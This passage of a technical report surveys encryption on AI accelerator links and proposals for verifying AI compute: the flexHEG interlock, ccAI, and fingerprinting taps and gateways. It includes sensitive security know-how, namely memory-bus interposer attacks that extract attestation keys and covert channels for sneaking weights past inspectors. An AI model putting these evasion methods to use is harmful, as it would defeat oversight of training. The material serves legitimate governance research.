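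| Step | Where the encryption happens | Speed of the link in each direction | Where plaintext is still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encryptor | A box on the line | 10 Mb/s around 2000, 400 Gb/s now | Everywhere on the red side |
| MACsec | Port chips, then switch chips | 1 to 10 Gb/s at first, 400 Gb/s or more now | Inside every switch |
| IPsec or TLS in hardware | Network card or DPU | Up to 800 Gb/s | Between the card and the processor |
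| PCIe IDE | Processor and accelerator | 1 Tb/s on Rubin | On the links between accelerators |
| NVLink encryption | Accelerator | 12 Tb/s on Rubin (half of its lowered total of 3 TB/s) | Inside the accelerator package |

### Why separate boxes fell behind

A separate box needs its own ports, power supply, casing and cooling, while a circuit inside a chip shares those the chip already has. The military TACLANE encryptors in the field by 2003 cost nearly $10,000 each. If most were the original 10 Mb/s model, the price was about $1,000 for each megabit per second. Boxes have since become far cheaper per bit, but they still need this duplicate equipment.

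Petrie and Aarne estimate that if an H100 used its ordinary arithmetic circuits for encryption, at about 75 operations per byte, encrypting PCIe traffic would take 0.5 percent of the chip's computing power, NVLink traffic 3 percent, and memory traffic 11 percent. Dedicated circuits would be more efficient. The 11 percent figure helps explain why chip makers have left memory traffic inside the package unencrypted.

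A separate device also uses more power, because every bit has to make an extra trip between chips. If a trip takes about 5 picojoules per bit, a plausible figure for fast electrical links over short distances, the extra one would draw 120 watts for a Rubin chip's NVLink traffic at 3 TB/s, the lower speed NVIDIA published in September 2026. That comes to 8.6 kilowatts for a rack of 72 chips, not counting the power used for encryption.

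Built-in encryption can also add almost no delay. In counter mode, the cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits from the key and a counter, and the chip combines this stream with the data in one fast step. Petrie and Aarne note that the hardware can prepare the stream before the data arrives and send the check value separately afterwards. A separate encryptor can do the same, but moving the data into and out of the box still adds delay.

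When many accelerators need the sum of their results, an NVLink switch can also add the numbers as they pass through, which according to NVIDIA cuts the traffic for that operation by up to half. The switch has to read the numbers to add them, so separate encryptors beside each accelerator would either block this feature or need matching devices at the other end of the cable to decrypt the data just before it reached the switch.

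Security is another reason, because even a fast encryption box leaves plaintext on the wire between it and the chip. An army can guard that wire, but a company renting accelerators in someone else's data centre can't, and the attacker it fears may be the data centre's own technician.

### Encryption inside Graphcore's accelerator

Confidential computing protects a workload from the operator of the machine it runs on. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose contents the operator can't read or change. The hardware can also sign an attestation, a statement of which software it has loaded and how it is configured, so a remote customer can check these before sending secrets.

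Graphcore, a British chip maker, built this into an accelerator with Microsoft. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe a prototype from 2020 that works without trusting the server at all:

1. A security controller on the board clears the accelerator's memory, locks the server out of it, and signs an attestation of the chip's settings and the program it is about to run.
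2. The owners of the program and the data check the attestation from their own premises. If they are satisfied, they send their decryption keys to the controller.
3. The accelerator asks the server for data in encrypted blocks of up to 1,024 bytes. The server passes the blocks along but can't read them.
4. An encryption engine at the chip's edge checks and decrypts each block as it enters.
5. The finished model leaves the chip encrypted, with a key that only the agreed recipients get.

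A 1,024-byte block includes a 16-byte starting value that makes each encryption different and a 16-byte check value, so the protection uses about 3 percent of the link's capacity. Two engines in each direction, running at 16 GB/s each, keep up with the PCIe link. The added circuits take up less than 1 percent of the chip.

Vaswani and colleagues measured the cost by training three image-recognition models of increasing size:

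| Model | Images per second, unprotected | Images per second, protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 27,430 | 17,342 | 58% |
| ResNet-56 | 8,846 | 7,734 | 14% |
| ResNet-110 | 2,939 | 2,849 | 3% |

The percentages differ so much because protection added a nearly fixed time, roughly half a minute, to training runs that took between one and eighteen minutes without it. Half a minute would be negligible in a run that lasts weeks. Setting up and closing down the TEE accounted for 96 percent of the extra time, and encryption during the run for only 4 percent.

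The test provides less evidence about encryption at full speed. The images are only about 3 KB each, so even the fastest run needed only about 84 MB of images per second, well under 1 percent of the link's capacity. The prototype also used a single accelerator at a reduced clock speed. It did not encrypt the links between accelerators, and its security controller was a separate chip with an unprotected connection. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access could attack both, and say that a later generation could close the gaps.

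### NVIDIA's multi-GPU systems

NVIDIA's accelerators followed a similar path, and the links between chips were again the last to get protection. The generations, in order, are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin.

| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink | Link to the main processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted in software |
| Blackwell | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted in software, or with IDE if the processor supports it |
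| Rubin | 72 GPUs | Encrypted | Encrypted in hardware |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Blackwell has circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to its full speed, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* But customers had to wait for a driver that could use the circuits. One user in the thread found that NVLink disappeared when he turned on confidential computing, and was later told that support would come in another release. Another post confirms that the encryption now works on eight GPUs.

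Encrypting the link between the processor and the GPU in software requires an extra copy of the data. The GPU can't read the protected memory of a TEE on the processor, so the driver encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. IDE removes the extra copy by letting the GPU read the protected memory directly over an encrypted link.

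NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports a test on eight-GPU Blackwell systems running a large language model, Qwen 3.5. Throughput fell by between 1.0 and 7.5 percent. The company advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but the average across its 14 test settings is about 96 percent. The average loss of about 4 percent is within the 5 percent burden that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept if regulation required it. NVIDIA attributes the loss to starting each piece of work on the GPU and to transfers from the processor, and doesn't mention NVLink. The test covers only answering queries, so the result may not carry over to training, which depends more heavily on NVLink.

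Rubin extends the protected area to a whole rack. NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell rack used the Grace processor, which had no confidential computing. Rubin's Vera processor has it, and the rack encrypts PCIe, NVLink and the direct link between processor and GPU. NVIDIA's list of encrypted links doesn't include the one between a GPU and the memory in its own package, so VentureBeat's claim that the rack "encrypts every bus" is too strong. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

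### Cheap boards on the memory link

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs of server processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three used an inexpensive board placed on the link between the processor and its main memory. The first two worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the type in current servers, with equipment costing under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

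Server processors encrypt what they write to main memory, so a board on the link can capture only ciphertext. But on the affected machines, the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. Intel (2025) explains that an observer can use this to match ciphertext to plaintext when the data has few possible values. Nertney and Mandakolathur call such repetition "unacceptable" on the PCIe link, where NVIDIA's chips change a value in the encryption with every message. Changing a value with every write to main memory is harder, because the processor would have to store and fetch an extra value for every small block of data.

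The researchers extracted the secret keys that the processors use to sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines. An attacker with such a key can run an AI workload unprotected and still pass NVIDIA's confidential computing checks. The researchers didn't have to break the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified (2025)* describes NVIDIA's design as extending the trusted area from the processor to the GPU, so the GPU's guarantees depend on the processor's.

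The TEE.fail attack needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes. This is a moderate worry for cloud customers, since most cloud companies have little to gain and much to lose from attacking them. An AI company that wants to break a rule it is subject to already has the access and control it needs.

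AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its product isn't meant to defend against physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against interposer boards on the PCIe and memory links among NVIDIA's goals, while excluding "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA could not meet this goal alone, since its GPUs relied on processors whose makers had ruled out such protection. Rubin racks use NVIDIA's own processor instead. Its main memory is also on removable modules, and the 2025 attacks don't show whether the processor has the same weakness.

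These attacks are the chip-level version of going around a data diode, because the attackers used a different wire while the encryption on NVLink and PCIe kept working. A stolen signing key also works away from its original machine, so an attacker who opened one server could use its key to vouch for accelerators in another building. A verifier could limit the damage by recording which key belongs to which server and watching for keys used anywhere else.

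### What the buyer gives up

Buyers of separate encryptors can choose the maker, test a sample and replace a model that turns out to be bad, but buyers of chips with built-in encryption have to accept what comes with the chip. On Blackwell, NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each GPU at manufacture, and its attestation service compares the GPU's report with a list of known-good values that NVIDIA supplies. NVIDIA also offers a version that works without a connection to its service, but customers still check the GPU against NVIDIA's list.

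Designers can reduce this dependence. In Graphcore's prototype, the security controller generates its own secret the first time it starts and never reveals it, even to the manufacturer. Its signing keys also change whenever the firmware changes, so altered firmware can't pass as the original. Vaswani and colleagues chose this design because they assumed an attacker might control the factory. Customers still have to trust Graphcore's design and the certificates it issues.

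Link security is also harder to audit when it is built into a chip. A separate encryptor has a clear boundary, and auditors can examine everything inside it. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading a security function throughout an accelerator makes outside audits difficult, partly because the rest of the chip is a trade secret. They suggest keeping the function in its own block, whose design the maker could publish. But an auditor would still have to confirm that the finished chip contains the published block and that no other circuit bypasses it.

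Nobody can add encryption circuits to a chip after it is made, so Hopper's eight-GPU systems will send plaintext over NVLink for as long as they run. A rule that required encrypted NVLink would have to exempt these systems or force their owners to replace them.

### Why governments still buy boxes

General Dynamics recently released a 400 Gb/s encryptor module, so there is still a market for separate boxes. An army base has only a few lines to the outside and can put a box on each, while a rack of 72 accelerators would need hundreds. The lines between bases are also slower than NVLink, and a few microseconds of added delay matter little over hundreds of kilometres.

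A government also benefits more than a cloud company does from keeping encryption in a separate device. The NSA can certify one small device for use with computers from many makers, and the army can replace those computers on a separate schedule. If the encryption were in each computer's processor, every new processor would need its own evaluation, and the keys would share a chip with software that Rushby considered too complex to verify. The agency also controls the device's design, keys and updates, which the maker would control in a commercial chip.

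The 2025 attacks partly support this caution. Unlike a server's memory slot, a military encryptor has tamper circuits that erase its keys. But the army also keeps its servers behind guards, so the same attacks would be hard to carry out on them.

### Who gains

The chip maker gains most from moving link security into the chip. It sells security as a feature, holds the keys that make attestations believable, and decides when each feature becomes available. Customers who rent accelerators also gain. According to VentureBeat, they can check the cloud provider cryptographically instead of relying on a contract, although TEE.fail showed that this check depends on the provider's physical security. An owner that runs its own data centre gets protection against outsiders without buying thousands of boxes.

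An outside verifier gains much less. Attestation can show which software an accelerator loaded, but as Petrie and Aarne note, it doesn't stop the owner from running other software without a TEE. In Graphcore's design, parties that distrust one another can each read the training script, compile it separately and confirm that they all get the same program. The chip's attestation then shows that it ran that program. This requires the AI company to show its script to the others, which is the kind of disclosure that flexHEG is meant to avoid.

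Encrypted NVLink can even make a verifier's job harder. A tap or separate inline device on the link would pick up only ciphertext, so it could measure little more than the volume and timing of the traffic. To check the content, the verifier's device would need the keys, which only the chip maker could arrange to provide. Otherwise, the owner would have to switch off the chip's own encryption and let the device encrypt the traffic instead. The wire between the chip and the device would then carry plaintext, so the secure enclosure would have to cover that wire too.

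## How do current proposals for AI accelerators use these precedents?

An inspector who can't get the keys to a chip's encrypted links can put a device elsewhere between the chip and the outside world. Current proposals differ mainly in how far from the chip they put it. A device close to the chip can follow the computation in detail but has to handle very high data rates. A device at the edge of the building handles far less traffic, but the inspector has to infer what happened inside from the data entering and leaving.

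### Where the flexHEG interlock would go

Petrie and Aarne list four possible places for the interlock: on the accelerator's main chip, on a small separate chip beside it, inside the memory stacks, or in a separate component that relays network traffic. Space is tight in the first three because anything added near the chip or its memory can lengthen the path between them. All three also require help from the accelerator or memory maker. Memory is attractive because every leading accelerator needs it and an interlock there could take snapshots of a model as it trains. But today's memory stacks have little or no programmable computing ability, though Samsung and other makers are trying to add it.

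For a version that outsiders could add to existing systems, the two authors prefer to replace the network card. The card already carries all traffic to other racks. Current cards can encrypt 800 Gb/s, run custom programs and read the accelerator's memory directly over PCIe. Data centre operators can change the card without changing the accelerator, as Amazon does in its NVIDIA racks.

However, the card isn't on the NVLink connections, so the 72 chips in a rack can work together for hours without sending anything through it. To monitor that work, the card would have to read the chips' memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled owner might fake these readings, which pass through several other components, and NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocks outside devices from reading the memory. The retrofit therefore loses much of the interlock's main advantage, which is that nothing can enter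 the accelerator without passing through the interlock.

The closest precedent is Amazon's Nitro card, the proposal's stated inspiration, although here the company under restriction would physically possess the card. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and protocols. According to the proposal, replacing these would probably be costly.

### How an encrypted cluster forms

The interlock could decide which chips may work together by controlling their encryption keys. Petrie and Aarne describe the process in seven steps:

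1. The owner declares which accelerators will send data to which others, with a unique number for each.
2. Each guarantee processor lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It looks up their public keys in a local table, or asks an outside authority to approve the connections and supply the keys. The authority can attach limits on bandwidth or time.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the circuits that encrypt outgoing data.
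5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

This closely resembles the way two HAIPE encryptors set up a connection, except that each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, because accelerators often send the same data to many others. An attacker who extracts the keys from one device can therefore read and forge messages from every device that sends to it. As a partial remedy, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with a private key that the recipients don't have.

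AI chip links would also differ from military encryptors in who controls the keys. An army issues keys so that its own units can communicate. With AI chips, the authority issuing keys could refuse one to stop a company from connecting too many chips, and it would learn the layout of every cluster it approved.

The estimate that encrypting NVLink would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power comes from a short calculation. The authors assume 50 operations to encrypt each byte and 25 to make it tamper-evident. They multiply the 75 operations by the link's speed and divide by the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second:

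900 × 10⁹ × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

For PCIe, the printed formula mistakenly uses the memory speed of 3,000 GB/s, but the correct 128 GB/s does give the stated 0.5 percent. Nobody measured either figure, and both are probably too low for encryption on today's H100, because the chip reaches its peak speed in circuits built for multiplying matrices, which are poorly suited to the steps of a cipher. If the interlock can't encrypt everything, the paper suggests checking the authenticity of a random part of the traffic.

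To make owners install new rules, the guarantee processor could require a fresh licence at regular intervals and stop working without one. With three-month licences, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but need frequent deliveries to data centres that may have no internet connection. A data diode could deliver the licences. This closely resembles how power stations and armies use diodes, because the owner wants the diode to keep working.

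### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne's most detailed example of a rule limits the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model. Each interlock keeps a log with an entry for each accelerator that has contributed to its data. It attaches the log to everything it sends, and the receiver copies any new entries and keeps the higher number where two entries conflict.

Separate entries for each chip prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 to that a second time, for a total of 5,000. With separate entries, A's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B.

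A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 MB, according to the paper's calculations. That is small compared with transfers of several gigabytes, but it would make a 1 MB message about 30 times as long. The paper suggests that some chips could summarise the counts for a group to shorten the log.

An owner could still split one large run into several smaller ones and feed the result of each into the next as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it, or had seen its cryptographic fingerprint (a short code calculated from the data) at least three months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would then take about two and a half years.

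Petrie and Aarne's scheme resembles the tachograph in that it keeps a running total that the operator has a motive to reduce, and it depends on accurate measurement at the source. Lorry drivers got around encrypted sensors by feeding them false motion, and a chip's owner would look for an equivalent. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can measure its own accelerator's work, perhaps from performance counters or power use. They want the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, so that it can check the measurement by recomputing random samples. This check would be stronger than any available for tachographs, because a roadside inspector can't make a lorry repeat its journey.

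### The enclosure and the schedule

The interlock is useful against a determined owner only if tampering disables the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable it. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage into the chip, a method that would work on existing accelerators. Chip makers could build in thousands of antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage closes permanently, but this would require redesigning the chip. The most experimental option is to ignite a reactive powder on the chip's surface.

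A larger enclosure would be quicker to develop because it could match a standard server tray or rack. But an attacker who opened it would reach many chips at once, and one broken chip could force an inspector to open it for repairs. One proposal is to include spare chips so that the enclosure could stay closed after a few failures.

They estimate that an outside team could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. By their figures, the separate projects would take at least 52 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. They expect deployment to take two to four years if the parts fit easily into existing systems, which from April 2025 means between 2027 and 2029. Their target of large-scale use by 2027 was therefore at the most optimistic end of their estimate.

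### A security controller on the PCIe link

The strongest test of an inline device on an accelerator link is *ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a project by Chinese universities and the technology company Ant Group. Many cloud companies still use accelerators without built-in encryption, such as NVIDIA's A100. ccAI protects a customer's data on these chips by placing a controller, built on an FPGA, between the accelerator and the server's PCIe connections. A small program in the customer's protected virtual machine encrypts data before it leaves, and the controller decrypts it just before it reaches the accelerator.

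The controller compares each packet's sender, destination, type and memory address with two tables of rules. It then blocks the packet, decrypts and checks it, checks it without decryption, or lets it through untouched. IPsec's policy table works in much the same way. Filtering used about 5 percent of the controller's logic circuits, while decryption and checking used 80 percent.

Wang and colleagues measured the delay by running language models with and without the controller:

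| Test | Added time |
|---|---|
| Whole answer, one question at a time | 0.05 to 0.71% |
| Whole answer, up to 96 questions at once | 0.50 to 5.67% |
| Time until the first word | 0.60 to 6.13% |
| Nine models with 1.3 to 83 billion parameters | 0.02 to 4.76% |
| Five accelerators from three makers | 0.34 to 2.40% |
| PCIe link at half or quarter speed | about 4.5% |

The first three rows use the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100. An earlier version without the team's optimisations took roughly eight to ten times as long to answer.

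These are good results for a separate device, but the tests put little load on the link, because answering a question sends little data over PCIe once the model is in the accelerator's memory. The tests used single accelerators and didn't measure training. The A100's PCIe link carries about 32 GB/s in each direction, a quarter of the speed of Rubin's.

ccAI most resembles a military encryptor, since it protects the person who sets its rules from everyone else, including the cloud company. To restrict that person instead, its designers would have to change most of the arrangement around the circuits:

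| | ccAI now | A version that restricts the user |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | The user | A regulator, or several states together |
| What the rules check | Who may send which packets where | What the accelerator is computing |
| Trusted parts | The user's virtual machine and the accelerator's own software | Neither |
| Attempts to crash the controller | Outside the design's scope | A likely attack, so it must fail closed |
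| Physical attack | Sensors in a sealed case report to the user | Sensors report to an inspector and disable the chip |
| Links covered | PCIe | PCIe and NVLink |

The last row matters because users can also connect A100s to each other through NVLink, which doesn't pass through the controller. The change in the second row is the hardest to make. The controller already has access to the decrypted data, but its rules depend on addresses and packet types, which look much the same in a permitted training run and a forbidden one.

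### Taps at the edge and inside

The researcher Naci Cankaya proposes recording traffic with a tap outside the accelerators. The tap would calculate a fingerprint of each piece of data and send it, with a timestamp, to an inspector. The company being inspected would keep the data. If the inspector later questioned a fingerprint, the company would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the company's declared work explains it.

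Cankaya's cost estimates depend on where the taps go:

| Location | Share of the data centre's cost | Traffic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Under 0.01% | All |
| Links to storage | 0.3 to 0.5%, or 0.6 to 0.75% in a more detailed calculation | All, as fingerprints |
| Optical links between accelerators | 0.2 to 1.5% | A random sample |
| Copper links inside a rack | No estimate | None without the chip maker's help |

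Tapping traffic at the data centre's edge is cheap because answers to customers take up little bandwidth. Even at 100 times the traffic Cankaya estimates for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each would be enough. These would cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for a data centre of that size. The estimates cover only parts, not the guards, cameras and inspections needed to ensure that no cable bypasses the tap.

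The edge taps would be active, so they could also delay and reshape the traffic. Inside the data centre, Cankaya prefers passive taps because they wouldn't slow the accelerators. A splitter on each fibre would divert 5 or 10 percent of the light, and an optical switch would randomly select one fibre at a time. Reading 0.01 percent of the traffic from a unit of 256 GPUs would still require processing about 20 Gb/s. The company wouldn't know which piece of data the inspector would get, and each piece is distinctive enough to compare with a rerun of the declared work.

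Diverting 10 percent of the light weakens the main signal by about 0.5 decibels, and Cankaya concludes from measurements of Meta's equipment that even this loss would noticeably raise the number of link failures. Supply is also an obstacle. One optical switch for every 256 GPUs would mean about 390,000 switches for the equivalent of 100 million H100s, the number he expects to be in use by 2027. He cites a forecast of just over 50,000 switches a year for the whole industry by 2029.

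Copper cables carry most of the traffic inside NVIDIA's racks, and nobody can passively split an electrical signal at the speeds these cables run. An active tap could use a retimer, a chip that receives a signal, cleans it up and sends it on. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay. A message between two GPUs in a rack crosses two cables and a switch, so retimers on both cables would add about 120 nanoseconds, or about 5 percent of the time an H100 needs to send 1 MB. Retimer makers would also have to add an output for the copied data, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

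He points to stock exchanges as evidence that fast taps can work where people have reasons to cheat. Traders may try to hide what they do, and regulators require complete, precisely timed records. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, has deployed dozens of FPGA-based devices that record traffic without loss. This is a strong precedent for the speed and accuracy of a tap, but weaker evidence that a tap can resist tampering, because the exchange controls the building and the taps, and the traders only connect to them. An AI company under inspection would control the building as well as the traffic.

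Cankaya's other example is a network card from the German company Infodas, approved for German, EU and NATO data classified up to SECRET. Its FPGA gets its final configuration in a secure facility after manufacture, so the chip factory knows little about what to sabotage. But the card protects its owner, and its users accept the German approval, whereas rival states would have no certifier they all accept.

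### Letting the inspected company watch the output

FlexHEG is meant to provide a processor that everyone can trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different makers and act only when at least two agree. This resembles CSfC's two-layer approach, except that rival states would choose the suppliers.

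Cankaya's alternative lets the inspector use a processor that only the inspector trusts. A passive splitter on the tap's outgoing fibre gives the company a copy of every bit that the inspector receives. The company has the original data, so it can calculate the fingerprints itself and compare them with its copy. Any difference means that the tap is broken or sending something else. The company can't alter what the inspector receives, because the splitter and other optical parts let light through in only one direction.

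A fingerprint has one correct value, which the company can calculate itself, so it can check the tap's output without examining the tap's circuits. This check would be hard to do with a nuclear inspector's information barrier, because the host can't independently calculate what a radiation detector should read.

This arrangement detects a leak only after the data has left. A single false 256-bit fingerprint could carry out an encryption key before the company discovered it. Correct fingerprints could also carry a hidden message through their order or timing, so Cankaya wants the tap to send them in a fixed order at fixed intervals. If the tap is active, the company also has to check that the device hasn't altered the traffic, which it can do with passive taps on both sides of the device.

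### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops the edge tap into a detailed design called the Secure Gateway Device. Every packet entering or leaving the data centre would pass through one. The device records a fingerprint of the packet's contents, rewrites any header fields that could hide a message, and evens out packet timing.

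Some header fields have to be random, because an attacker who could predict them might hijack a connection. But whoever chose the random numbers could use them as a covert channel. The device therefore gets them by a kind of coin flip:

1. The company and the inspector each pick a secret number and publish a commitment, a code that fixes the number without revealing it.
2. After both have committed, they reveal their numbers.
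3. The device combines the two numbers and writes the result into the headers.

The result is random as long as one side chose honestly, and neither side can control it. The device also evens out the timing of the fingerprints, so the inspector's equipment can't use it to send out hidden messages.

The gateway most closely resembles Rushby's censor. Both check what crosses a single path out of a protected area, but the gateway overwrites suspicious fields, while the censor mainly rejects them. Earlier researchers built tools that overwrite fields in this way, called active wardens, in software and on network switches. Unlike those wardens, which served one owner, the gateway has to satisfy two parties who suspect each other of cheating.

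Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device and estimated its costs, but they haven't built it. They expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. One gap the gateway can't close is that the company can hide instructions in ordinary customer questions, since nobody can say in advance what a question should contain. The gateway is therefore meant only to prevent the results of a forbidden training run from leaving unnoticed, not to stop the run from starting. A model trained this way could remain in the building until its owner decided to break the agreement openly.

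The inspector also has to rerun the same questions to confirm that the model's answers are genuine. AI systems often give slightly different answers on a second run, and a company could hide data in the differences that the inspector tolerates.

nacicankaya tries to estimate how much could still get out. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might produce 100 million tokens a second. To smuggle out one token in every thousand, its owner would need a hidden channel of 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s. Cankaya guesses that a well-designed gateway could reduce the hidden capacity to about 100 bits per second, enough for about six tokens. He calls these figures informed guesses, because he had no data on real traffic at the edge of an AI data centre. At that rate, 1 TB of weights would take about 2,500 years to leave, but a 256-bit key would take less than three seconds.

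### Signals that avoid the cable

An owner might also try to send data without using the cables. Cankaya concludes from published experiments that malicious software can make a computer's memory emit radio signals that carry about 1,000 bits per second at three metres and about 100 at seven metres. Channels that use sound or heat are slower still. He suggests covering the remaining signals with radio jamming and acoustic noise, which would cause little disruption in a building that needs neither wireless links nor quiet. He hasn't tested this in a data centre.

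Jamming has a precedent from the 1940s, when Bell's engineers proposed masking a cipher machine's emissions with other signals. Those emissions were accidental, whereas the owner of a data centre under inspection might build a transmitter on purpose. The published transmission rates come from ordinary computer parts. A small hidden radio would be thousands of times faster, so jamming would have to be combined with searches for equipment that doesn't belong there.

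### Limiting how fast chips can talk

Regulators could also limit how fast groups of accelerators exchange data, without reading any of it. Cankaya estimates that a 256-GPU unit answering customers needs less than 1 Gb/s, while its links to other units can carry about 200 Tb/s. Suppose several of these units train a model together and each must send 1 TB of results after every step. This would take under a tenth of a second at the links' full speed, but more than two hours with a limit of 1 Gb/s. The limit would barely affect the service to customers. Cankaya and colleagues mention earlier work on network equipment that uses such limits to restrict the kinds of work a cluster can do.

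A slow link enforces such a limit physically, much as the missing fibre does in a data diode, but a company can change its training method to send less data. Some methods exchange results only once every few hundred steps, which makes training somewhat less efficient. If a step took ten seconds and the units exchanged results every 500 steps, they would compute for about 83 minutes between exchanges. If each exchange took a little over two hours, training would run at about 40 percent of its full speed, which a determined owner might accept.

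The United States has already tried a milder limit. Its export rules of October 2022 covered powerful chips with fast links, and NVIDIA responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. Petrie and Aarne describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 56 days, partly by carefully overlapping computing and communication. A year after the first rules, the US government stopped using link speed as a criterion. The nearest precedent is NVIDIA's mining limit, since the company weakened its own product in both cases. Unlike the miners, DeepSeek did not have to remove the limit, because it designed its work around the slower links.

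Larger racks also weaken any limit on the links between them. Cankaya thinks that a future NVIDIA system with 576 GPUs could train a model at the early 2026 frontier in a single rack. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a whole training run could finish without using the links between pods.

### What governments have asked for

Existing rules create some demand for the information these devices would provide. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers count the operations and notify the regulator themselves, so the law doesn't depend on a device like the interlock.

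American lawmakers have been more interested in where chips are than in what they compute. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. Location verification would help detect smuggling, but inspectors couldn't use it to find out what a chip is computing. It is also technically easier, because a chip can answer occasional messages without a device on its fast links.

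NVIDIA, the main chip maker, and China, whose government would be subject to stronger controls, have both opposed them. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any and argued publicly against building in kill switches. It compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read protected calls and sold poorly.

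This opposition affects some designs more than others. An interlock inside the accelerator and a tap on copper NVLink both need a chip maker's cooperation. The gateway at the data centre's edge can use parts already on sale, so a government could test it without waiting for NVIDIA to agree.
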